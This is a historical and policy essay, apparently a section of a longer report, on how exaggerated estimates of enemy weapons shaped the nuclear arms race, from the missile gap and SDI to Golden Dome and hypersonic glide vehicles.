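The Air Force stood to gain from a high count of Soviet missiles, but its officers disagreed on the number. Its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and ICBMs, gave higher estimates than Air Force headquarters. SAC intelligence officers told audiences that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced the lowest estimates.

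Budgets do not fully explain the differences between the estimates, though. The intelligence offices of the State Department and the Joint Staff had no missiles to buy, yet their estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The accuracy of the Navy's low figures in 1960 owed something to luck as well as judgment, because its intelligence chief had doubted Soviet technical ability for years. The same habit had led him at first to refuse to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

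Some experts outside the government used figures that they thought were cautious but were too high. RAND analysts often tested whether their conclusions would hold under different assumptions. Since they had seen estimates that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, they thought it conservative to examine an attack with 150 or 250. After 1958 they received their figures only from the Air Force, and few of them knew that other services expected far fewer missiles. Albert Wohlstetter's influential article "The Delicate Balance of Terror," which warned in January 1959 that a surprise attack might destroy SAC, came out of RAND's studies. Wohlstetter insisted that his argument did not depend on who had more missiles, but it still required the Soviet Union to have enough of them to destroy SAC's bases.

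Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, used the missile gap against Eisenhower before the 1960 election. Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, heard mainly the Air Force's figures. Eisenhower could not answer him fully without revealing the U-2. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the claims of a missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that a range of estimates is easy to use politically because each side can quote the end that suits it.

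British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did, even though both worked from very similar raw material, and in some cases probably the same material. The difference came mainly from their assumptions. The Americans had assumed since 1957 that the Soviet Union wanted a large ICBM force "as rapidly as possible," and they filled the gaps in their information accordingly. Some conservatism in both countries' intelligence services also played a part. The British method was not generally better, since for most of the period they did relatively poorly on the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Europe.

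### How the error came to light

Corona was the first American program of photographic spy satellites. In August 1960, on its fourteenth attempt, it returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The images were blurrier than the U-2's and at first showed nothing about ICBM deployment. A satellite launched in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. As coverage grew, analysts could examine the places where the Air Force suspected missiles. Many were not missile sites, and others were still in early construction.

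Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had offered his services to the CIA and the British. He met their officers in April 1961 and told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM program when the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs. He also warned that it would eventually have many, because the whole economy served the effort. The CIA did not rely on his word alone, since a single agent could be mistaken or passing on a deception. His report carried more weight once the photographs agreed with it.

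The agencies also learned why the Soviet Union had deployed so few ICBMs. Its first, which they called the SS-6, was powerful enough to launch the Soviet satellites, but it was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long and each site needed a lot of equipment. The agencies concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. One clue to that missile was an accident in October 1960, when a new type of ICBM, later known as the SS-7, exploded at the test range and killed or injured hundreds of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

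In September 1961 a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads, too few for an effective first strike. The agencies issued their corrected estimate two weeks later. The Air Force still insisted on about 50 launchers. It argued that the first Soviet missile had performed well for years, so the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. The missile had tested well, but the same inference about deployment had misled the agencies since 1957.

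### What Gilpatric revealed

The public learned of the correction in stages. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961, months before the agencies cut their estimates, that the gap favored the United States. They could reach that conclusion even with an inflated Soviet count because they were comparing explosive power, reliability and accuracy as well as numbers of missiles. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. In September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped spread the alarm, reported that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs.

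On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric revealed in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that one purpose was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin.

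American officials made sure the message reached Moscow. They gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them, according to a letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg from Columbia University's School of International Affairs. The letter, held by the National Library of Medicine, sums up the message as "we know what you have."

Correcting the overestimate, which had made American leaders fear a Soviet first strike, also made an American first strike look more practical. The Soviet Union had only a small number of launchers, and they were unprotected. In September 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, some American planners proposed preparing a first strike for use if general war became necessary. They wanted the shortest possible list of targets, centered on Soviet long-range weapons, and hoped to spare Soviet civilians. Kennedy never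 ordered such an attack.

### How much of the American buildup did it cause?

RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) credits the missile gap with helping to set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War. Bird and Bird write that the shock of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. But this was partly a response to real events: a successful Soviet ICBM test and two satellites. The United States had also begun its own ICBMs before Sputnik. It was already due to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961, so some buildup would have taken place even with perfect intelligence.

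The fear of a surprise attack had a clearer influence on how SAC protected its bombers. The Air Force spread them over more bases and kept some of them in the air. Kaplan notes that it had its own reasons to like these measures. Planners who expected to lose bombers on the ground would order more of them, and constant flying would wear out the existing ones, so they would be replaced sooner. The Air Force rejected underground shelters, which would also have protected the bombers but would have taken money from new weapons. Spreading the bombers out made sense even against a smaller Soviet force, but keeping them in the air was more dangerous. In 1966 and 1968, long after the missile gap had closed, B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland and scattered plutonium.

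The strongest evidence against blaming the missile gap for the U.S. buildup is that the buildup continued after the estimates were corrected. McNamara gave an explanation in his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech. He said that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States insured itself against that possibility despite having no evidence that the Soviets planned to do so. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

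By this account, a worst-case forecast of future Soviet missiles, rather than a false count of existing ones, determined the size of the American force. Satellites could not correct the forecast because they could photograph only what existed. In his 1980 study of Kennedy's missile program, the Australian scholar Desmond Ball put more weight on domestic politics and bargaining among the White House, the Air Force and Congress. If he was right, the missile gap could still have mattered after 1961, because Kennedy had promised voters more missiles and could not easily tell them that the danger had been imaginary.

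The false belief in a missile gap probably explains much of the urgency of 1958 to 1961 and some of the political pressure that followed. It does not explain well why the United States had 1,000 ICBMs by 1967. The Air Force had wanted several thousand, so correcting the belief may even have helped McNamara hold the number down.

The American missile buildup contributed to a Soviet one. The Soviet ICBM force leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew quickly, and by 1971 it had reached the 1,450 that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that American analysts in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Garthoff thinks the analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and hardly considered that American weapons might change them. The Soviet buildup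 had other causes, including Khrushchev's retreat over Cuba in 1962, so the missile gap contributed only partly and indirectly.

### Did exposing the bluff bring missiles to Cuba?

Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in the spring of 1962, about half a year after Gilpatric's speech. Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued in a 1967 book that the two events were connected. In his account, Soviet leaders had always known that they were behind, but now they learned that the Americans knew it too, so they could no longer use missiles they didn't have to win concessions over Berlin. Building large numbers of new ICBMs would take years, but the Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba.

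The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), thought Khrushchev was motivated more by a wish to protect the Cuban revolution and spread it through Latin America. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke, and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he meant the missiles to defend Cuba and also to even out the balance of power.

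In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric described the missiles as an important tactical step rather than a major strategic move. He thought they would complicate American dealings with NATO and the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev may have hoped for more from them. The timing and the choice of missiles fit Hilsman's argument well, but no one can show that Khrushchev would have kept the missiles at home if Gilpatric had stayed silent. Exposure of the bluff was probably one cause of the deployment. The American threat to Cuba gave Khrushchev another motive, unrelated to the missile gap.

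## Did belief in missile defense change what the Soviet Union and Russia built?

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars," researched ways to shoot down Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Americans had feared nonexistent Soviet missiles during the missile gap, and now Soviet leaders had to decide how much to fear an American defense that had not been built yet.

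### What the defense would have had to do

A defense can attack a long-range missile at three stages of its flight. For the first few minutes, the engines burn brightly and all the warheads are still on one rocket, so a single hit destroys them all. But the missile is still near the country that launched it, and the defender would probably need weapons in orbit to reach it in time. The warheads then coast through space for about 20 minutes, perhaps among lightweight decoys that follow the same path. In the last minute or so, they fall through the atmosphere. The air slows the decoys and exposes the real warheads, but the defender has little time left to fire.

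A missile defense for American cities would have had to be nearly perfect. If the Soviet Union launched 8,000 warheads, a system that stopped 99 percent of them would let 80 through.

A much weaker defense could still matter if the United States attacked first. Suppose an American first strike left the Soviet Union with 400 warheads to fire back. A defense able to stop 300 warheads would block three-quarters of that retaliation, though it would make little difference against 8,000. Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of seeking this advantage. US intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defenses.

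The United States never deployed the shield planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs, told Congress that SDI's managers cut their cost estimate for a first phase from $145.7 billion to $69.1 billion in October 1988, partly by planning for fewer sensors and weapons. GAO put the program's cost through fiscal year 1993 at more than $30 billion. In May 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the "Star Wars era" over and made defense against shorter-range missiles the first priority.

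### The X-ray laser

Some of the boldest claims concerned the X-ray laser, a device that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was developing the laser. Roy Woodruff, who managed the work until he resigned in 1985, complained that his colleagues Edward Teller and Lowell Wood had given officials overly optimistic and incorrect information. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) examined his complaint.

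In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff wanted to send a correction saying that the agreement was only "qualitative" and that many physics questions remained. A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He said one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles launched within its view. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory that the laboratory had not tried in a nuclear test. In another draft letter, Woodruff judged such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely."

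Woodruff sent neither letter, because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he didn't. He did send the science adviser a memorandum in January 1984, which described two of the three measurements in question as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." He also briefed Nitze in person for about two hours. The laboratory's official presentations had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about which statements were accurate, and GAO did not try to settle the question. Its audit therefore does not establish that the other two men exaggerated and Woodruff told the truth.

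In April 1985, Wood briefed the director of the CIA using nuclear test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. In February 1986, Batzel told a congressional committee that no data supported the idea of a desk-sized device that could stop the whole Soviet force.

These letters and briefings went to American officials, so their direct effect was to make those officials overestimate an American weapon. That also gave Americans a reason to fear the Soviet Union. As GAO pointed out, if Soviet scientists could build an X-ray laser, American satellites might not survive an attack, and the designers of SDI would have to plan for such an attack.

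### The plan to fake a hit

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment included a plan to deceive the Soviet Union. The experiment aimed to destroy a dummy warhead over the Pacific by steering an interceptor into it. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear explosives because they could not aim precisely enough to hit their targets. For the first two of the four tests, in 1983, the Defense Department planned to make a near miss look like a hit, according to a summary of GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). It hoped to influence Soviet views of American missile defense and the arms control talks. The plan did not affect the outcome of either test, and the department dropped it before the third.

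The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history, calls the experiment's fourth test, in 1984, the first successful missile defense intercept by collision. In 1993, however, former Reagan administration officials told The New York Times that the program had rigged this test. They also said that deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars countering SDI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*.

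GAO found no evidence that anyone had rigged the fourth test. The interceptor steered with its own infrared sensor, and the collision destroyed the target, although some equipment from the abandoned deception plan was still on board. The auditors did find that the Defense Department had made the target easier for the sensor to see. They considered this reasonable, given doubts about the sensor, but the department had not told Congress. An actual Soviet warhead would have been harder to find, so anyone who knew only that the interceptor had hit its target could have overestimated what it would do in a war.

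GAO's audit did not determine whether the deception had led Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars, and Soviet records offer little evidence that it did.

### Moscow's first response

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* gives the best account of the Soviet response, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defense industry. Soviet experts were skeptical of SDI early on, partly because of their own failures. The Soviet government had ended a large program of lasers for missile defense in 1978, after the lasers proved too weak to stop a warhead. Shortly after Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely to reach even the prototype stage before about 2000.

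In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two broad programs of missile defense and space weapons anyway. Weapons designers had sought approval because they saw SDI as a chance to get money for their own projects, and officials who worried that such weapons would be destabilizing had no alternative to offer. The decision committed the country to research, not deployment, and aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a defense of its own.

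Most of the projects were older than SDI. The designers even included nearly all Soviet space launchers and satellites, among them the Mir space station, probably to make their funding more secure. The table shows these two programs and two that followed in 1987.

| Program | Approved | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | 1985 | Ground-based missile defenses, including the system around Moscow | The Moscow system entered experimental service in 1989 |
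| SK-1000 | 1985 | Space-based defenses and weapons against satellites | Work on beam weapons apparently stopped in 1987 |
| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | 1987 | Changes to missiles to help them get past a defense | Remained a set of contingency plans |
| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Weapons against satellites, launched from the ground or from aircraft | One ground-based system was in service from 1991 to 1993 |

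Work on Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites, had begun in 1976, but by 1984 the designers still had no suitable laser. The new attention led the government to order them in 1985 to launch a spacecraft the following year, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. The main purpose was to show that Soviet industry could build such things.

### Reykjavik and the cheaper answer

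At Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered Reagan deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would limit SDI. They disagreed mainly about testing in space. Reagan refused the limits, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer.

Two days after the summit, the Soviet leadership asked the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The proposals were mostly simple, and most used proven technology. Faster-burning engines would shorten the time in which a defense could attack a rising missile, and rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat over its surface. Designers also studied a version of their heaviest missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defense many targets early in the flight instead of one. By Soviet estimates, the antisatellite program Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less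 than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

Opinion in Moscow changed as confidence in these measures grew. In 1987 Soviet negotiators effectively stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Skif had become an embarrassment because the Soviet Union was asking the United States not to test weapons in space. In February 1987 officials canceled the experiments with its laser and targets. The spacecraft launched that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on its successor stopped by September.

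SDI clearly affected what the Soviet Union worked on, but overestimating SDI explains only part of this effect. Soviet leaders approved the 1985 programs despite experts' doubts, largely because the defense industry wanted them. The countermeasures were based on a more accurate understanding of SDI, and they made it easier to do without the expensive programs.

### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union or end the Cold War?

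Some writers give SDI much of the credit for the American victory in the Cold War. Peter Schweizer argues in his 1994 book *Victory* that a secret Reagan strategy hastened the Soviet collapse. In this view, SDI forced Soviet leaders to make concessions by confronting them with a technological race they could not afford.

There is evidence that SDI influenced the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders were extremely worried about the burden of military spending, and they made SDI a central issue at two summits. Soviet officials who later insisted they had seen through the program also admitted that it had seriously worried them. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has studied memoirs and Soviet documents and interviewed decision makers. He has always felt that the program played some role in the end of the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

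The claim about bankruptcy is the weaker one. The most expensive Soviet projects had begun long before SDI, and most of the others never got past paper research. Podvig found that Soviet officials gave little attention to moving money from military to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. He warns that figures for Soviet military spending are unreliable, so he judges the effort mainly by flight tests and deployed equipment. On that evidence, military spending was a heavy burden, but the response to SDI added little to it.

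The timing also counts against the claim that SDI forced Moscow to make concessions. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks in 1985 with essentially the same positions it had held in 1983. At Reykjavik, the dispute over SDI prevented an agreement. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, after Soviet leaders had become less afraid of the program. Podvig concludes that SDI made disarmament harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who favored confrontation.

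SDI may have added to Gorbachev's sense that his country was falling behind technologically. This more modest claim is harder to reject, because Kataev's papers mostly concern weapons programs and negotiating positions and are weaker evidence about Gorbachev's private reasons for reform.

### From the treaty to the nuclear torpedo

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet missile defenses small. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw, and in 2004 it began placing interceptors in Alaska and California to protect against a small attack, such as one from North Korea.

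Russia had little reason to fear the interceptors, judging by their test record. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reviewed a 1997 flight test of a sensor meant to distinguish warheads from decoys. Fox News reported that GAO found the Pentagon, two contractors and a review team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all exaggerated the test's success. The Pentagon replied that the program had stopped using that hardware more than four years earlier. Between 1999 and the end of 2023, interceptors hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests, all of which the military had planned in advance.

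The difference in numbers mattered even more. In 2018 the United States had 44 of these interceptors, which could have stopped at most 44 warheads, while the New START treaty allowed Russia 1,550 on deployed missiles and bombers.

Russia nevertheless used missile defense to justify new weapons. President Vladimir Putin announced several in 2018. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) calls this a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. But work on at least one of the weapons, the Avangard glide vehicle, had begun much earlier. It grew out of Albatros, a 1987 Soviet project to build a warhead that could glide past American defenses. The design bureau behind Albatros was the only Soviet missile bureau not developing an intercontinental missile, and the project was its way to get one. Russia tested the vehicle again in 2004 and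 presented it as an answer to the new American interceptors.

Status-6 is a giant nuclear-armed torpedo powered by a reactor. It became public in November 2015, when Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide at a meeting with Putin. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). The slide gave a range of up to 10,000 kilometers and a speed of up to 185 kilometers an hour. Launched from a submarine in Arctic waters, the torpedo would steer itself to the American coast, out of reach of any missile defense. In October 2025 Putin announced that the weapon, now called Poseidon, had run on its reactor in a test.

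Geist and Lohn attribute Status-6 to Russian fears that an American attack could destroy most of Russia's nuclear weapons and that missile defenses could stop the rest. That explanation fits the design, because the torpedo would be useful for retaliation even if the defenses worked. But prestige and the builders' interests may also have sustained the project, as they did Skif. The apparent leak suggests that Russia also wanted Americans to believe in the weapon years before it was ready.

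### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a system to defend the United States against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. That May he said the system, now called Golden Dome, would be working before the end of his term and would stop close to 100 percent of missiles.

In September 2026, the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more limited start. He said the Pentagon would link existing defenses by 2028 to protect against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. A second stage, due by 2035, would use new technologies such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons. Guetlein has put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office has estimated a cost of $1.2 trillion over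 20 years for a system able to do everything in Trump's order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems.

The interceptors in orbit are the most ambitious part of Golden Dome. Satellites in low orbits circle the Earth constantly, so only a few would be close enough to a launch site when a missile took off. The system could therefore need thousands of them (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed a first round of ground tests. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

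Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, has indicated that the next large payment is unlikely. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Angus King said that coverage of the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November, a former Pentagon official warned that the program might not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). Golden Dome's deputy director said that work was continuing that month with money the Pentagon had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

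Russian diplomats describe a more advanced and more aggressive program. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, said that Golden Dome included offensive strike capabilities (RIA Novosti, *Gatilov Questions the Defensive Nature of Golden Dome*, 2026). In October Konstantin Vorontsov of the Foreign Ministry told a UN committee that the project would put weapons in space in the very near future (RIA Novosti, *US Plans to Deploy Weapons in Space, Foreign Ministry Says*, 2026). If he meant a working set of interceptors, he overestimated how soon it could exist. But Russia has long campaigned for a ban on weapons in space, so its diplomats have a reason to exaggerate the danger, whatever its military planners believe.

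Other Russian commentary portrays Golden Dome as a danger mainly to the United States. *Golden Domes* (Kornev and Leonova, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, warns that the shield could ruin the American budget, which reverses the story about SDI.

In May 2025, China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to abandon its Golden Dome missile defense project. A later article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued that the system could not protect the United States from Russia or China but would set off an arms race. The Russian website InoSMI published a translation as *Golden Dome Won't Save the US From Russia* (2026).

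### Fear of what a defense might become

A defense that doesn't work can still cause an arms race. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future, but they expect rivals to respond to what the system might eventually do. Russian and Chinese planners can infer something about American aims from a huge budget and an order to defend against every enemy, even if the present interceptors are poor.

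This kind of fear can be rational because nuclear forces take a long time to change. In 1987 Soviet planners expected to build their countermeasures into missiles that would not be ready until the mid-1990s, so they had to estimate what defense those missiles would face then. McNamara used similar reasoning in the 1960s when he ordered American missiles as insurance against a Soviet buildup that had not yet happened.

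Whether such insurance is sensible depends on its price and on how long a state can safely wait to respond. The countermeasures the Soviet Union planned in 1987 were cheap, and Moscow meant to carry them out only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. If SDI came to nothing, the Soviet Union would lose little. Status-6 is much harder to justify this way. Russia did not need to build a new kind of weapon years in advance, because it can respond to a better defense more quickly by adding warheads to its existing missiles, especially since New START expired in February 2026.

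China has more reason than Russia to act early because its arsenal is much smaller, so a defense that could stop a few hundred warheads would be a greater threat to its ability to retaliate. But China was already building hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Concern about earlier American defenses may have contributed to that buildup, but Golden Dome could have affected only what China has done since the order.

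## Were hypersonic weapons overestimated?

Russia and China developed hypersonic weapons partly to get past American missile defenses. As they tested and fielded these weapons, many American officials concluded that the United States was falling behind.

A hypersonic weapon travels at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about a mile per second. There are two main kinds. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high speed, separates from it, glides through the upper atmosphere and dives at its target. A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that takes in air and works at very high speeds.

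Mach 5 is not a new speed for a weapon. Wright and Tracy point out in *Hypersonic Weapons* that any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometers reaches it. Warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at around Mach 20, but they coast through space on a predictable path, while a glide vehicle stays low and can turn.

Russia's Avangard and the DF-ZF, which China launches on its DF-17 missile, are glide vehicles. Russia's Zircon is a cruise missile. Kinzhal, which Russia also calls hypersonic, is an air-launched ballistic missile that steers with fins as it descends.

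### Invulnerable, invisible and twice as fast

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin told Russian legislators that Kinzhal flew at ten times the speed of sound and could overcome all existing and probably future air and missile defenses. He said that Avangard flew at more than 20 times the speed of sound, that its maneuvers made it "absolutely invulnerable to any air or missile defence system," and that he was not bluffing, according to the transcript in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*.

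American officials made strong claims too. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, said hypersonic targets were 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American warning satellites normally tracked. The next year General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that a ballistic missile from Russia would take roughly 30 minutes to arrive. He said a hypersonic weapon could take half that time or less, depending on its design and where Russia launched it. In 2020 the acting secretary of the Navy, Thomas Modly, said hypersonic technologies could "pose an existential threat to our nation."

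In August 2021 China reportedly used a space rocket to put a glide vehicle into orbit, and the vehicle then came down toward a target. A weapon like this could approach the United States over the South Pole and avoid warning systems that watch the north. China's Foreign Ministry said China had carried out a routine test of a space vehicle. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called the event "very close" to a Sputnik moment, referring to the Soviet launch that helped start the missile gap scare. The glider was the new element, since the Soviet Union had already deployed an orbital nuclear weapon in the 1960s.

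### Flight time and heat

In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) used a computer model to check the claims about speed and visibility. They drew on flight data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, and compared a glider with a ballistic warhead of the same weight launched on the same rocket.

The lift that keeps a glider up also creates drag, about one unit for every 2.6 units of lift in the glider modeled here. The model glider begins its glide about 10 minutes after launch, at an altitude of 49 kilometers and a speed of 6.1 kilometers per second. After gliding about 6,000 kilometers, it has lost half its speed. A ballistic warhead meets almost no air until near the end of its flight. On its usual high arc, it follows a longer path than the glider and arrives slightly later. If the rocket sends it on a flatter path, called a depressed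 trajectory, it arrives before the glider.

A glider would take about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States. It would have to start much closer to arrive in the 15 minutes Hyten gave, and a ballistic missile launched from there would also arrive sooner. Hyten did mention the launch point, so his answer was misleading but not strictly false.

Drag also heats the glider. At 5.4 kilometers per second, most of the model glider's upper surface is between about 1,000 and 1,700 degrees Celsius, while a ballistic warhead in space is usually below 27 degrees. The hot glider shines brightly in infrared light, which American warning satellites detect. Tracy and Wright estimated that the older satellites could detect objects as dim as about 20 kilowatts per steradian (a unit for how strongly an object shines in a given direction), and the newer ones could detect objects as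 dim as about 6.

A glider that starts gliding at 6 kilometers per second stays bright enough for the older satellites to detect for 19 minutes, during which it covers about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer satellites could detect it for almost the whole glide. Once it became too dim for them, it could turn aside by at most about 200 kilometers.

Griffin was comparing gliders with the exhaust of a large rocket, which gives off more than 1,000 units. A glider 20 times dimmer would still give off about 50 units, more than either kind of satellite needs to detect it. Satellites could therefore detect gliders even if they are as dim as he said.

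These results are less certain for the newer satellites. Their real sensitivity is secret, so Tracy and Wright relied on a 2004 study of a similar hypothetical system. Detecting a glider is also easier than tracking it accurately enough to shoot it down. Slower gliders are dimmer, and the model glider becomes too dim for the older satellites to detect once it slows to 3.5 kilometers per second, or about Mach 11. The DF-ZF reportedly flies at Mach 5 to 10, so if it is similar in size and shape to the model, those satellites might detect its launch but not its glide.

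### What low flight and turning add

Ground-based radar cannot detect objects hidden by the curve of the Earth, so it detects a low-flying glider much later than a ballistic warhead. Wright and Tracy estimate that it could detect a shorter-range glider from about 400 kilometers away. At 3 kilometers per second, the glider would cover that distance in a little over two minutes. Defenders might have time for only one attempt to intercept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025). A country without warning satellites would be worse off, since its first warning might come from the radar.

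The glider's ability to turn makes its target hard to predict. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) accepts that the United States would probably detect the launch and that the glider would be no faster than a ballistic warhead. But American commanders would not know its path, so they would have trouble telling what it was aimed at and where to send interceptors. Turning, however, uses some of the lift that holds the glider up, so the glider loses speed and range.

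Gliders can also fly underneath some defenses. The interceptors that protect the United States from long-range missiles work only above an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and THAAD, a shorter-range American system, works only above about 40. Patriot can hit lower targets, but each battery typically protects only the area within a few tens of kilometers.

Whether a Patriot can hit a glider depends mostly on speed. At a given altitude, the force a glider or interceptor can use to turn grows with the square of its speed, and an interceptor has to turn two to three times as hard as its target to hit it reliably. Wright and Tracy estimate that the newest Patriot interceptor flies at about Mach 6 and could reliably hit only gliders that have slowed to about that speed. A glider could get past it by staying faster than this for most of its dive, but would have to start the dive at about Mach 10.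 If it has to glide 1,000 kilometers first, it must start gliding at about Mach 13.

### A cheaper way to do the same job

A ballistic missile can also carry a warhead that maneuvers near the end of its flight. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (January 2023) estimated that buying 300 hypersonic missiles and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, while 300 ballistic missiles with maneuverable warheads and the same range would cost $13.4 billion. The hypersonic missiles cost more partly because they have to survive temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

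The budget office found that both kinds of missile would be fast, accurate and hard to stop. Hypersonic missiles would have a better chance of getting through only if the opponent had highly effective long-range defenses, and no likely American opponent did. They would be useful mainly against targets that were well defended and extremely urgent. For less urgent targets, ordinary cruise missiles would be cheaper.

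This comparison was about American weapons. Russia and China have more reason to want gliders because the United States has long-range interceptors. This is especially true of China, whose arsenal is smaller.

### The record in Ukraine

Putin's claim about Kinzhal was proved wrong in May 2023, when a Patriot shot one down near Kyiv, as the Pentagon confirmed. Later that month, Ukraine said it had shot down six more in one night, which Russia denied. A missile with a top speed of Mach 10 can be much slower as it nears its target, which may help explain why Patriots could hit Kinzhals.

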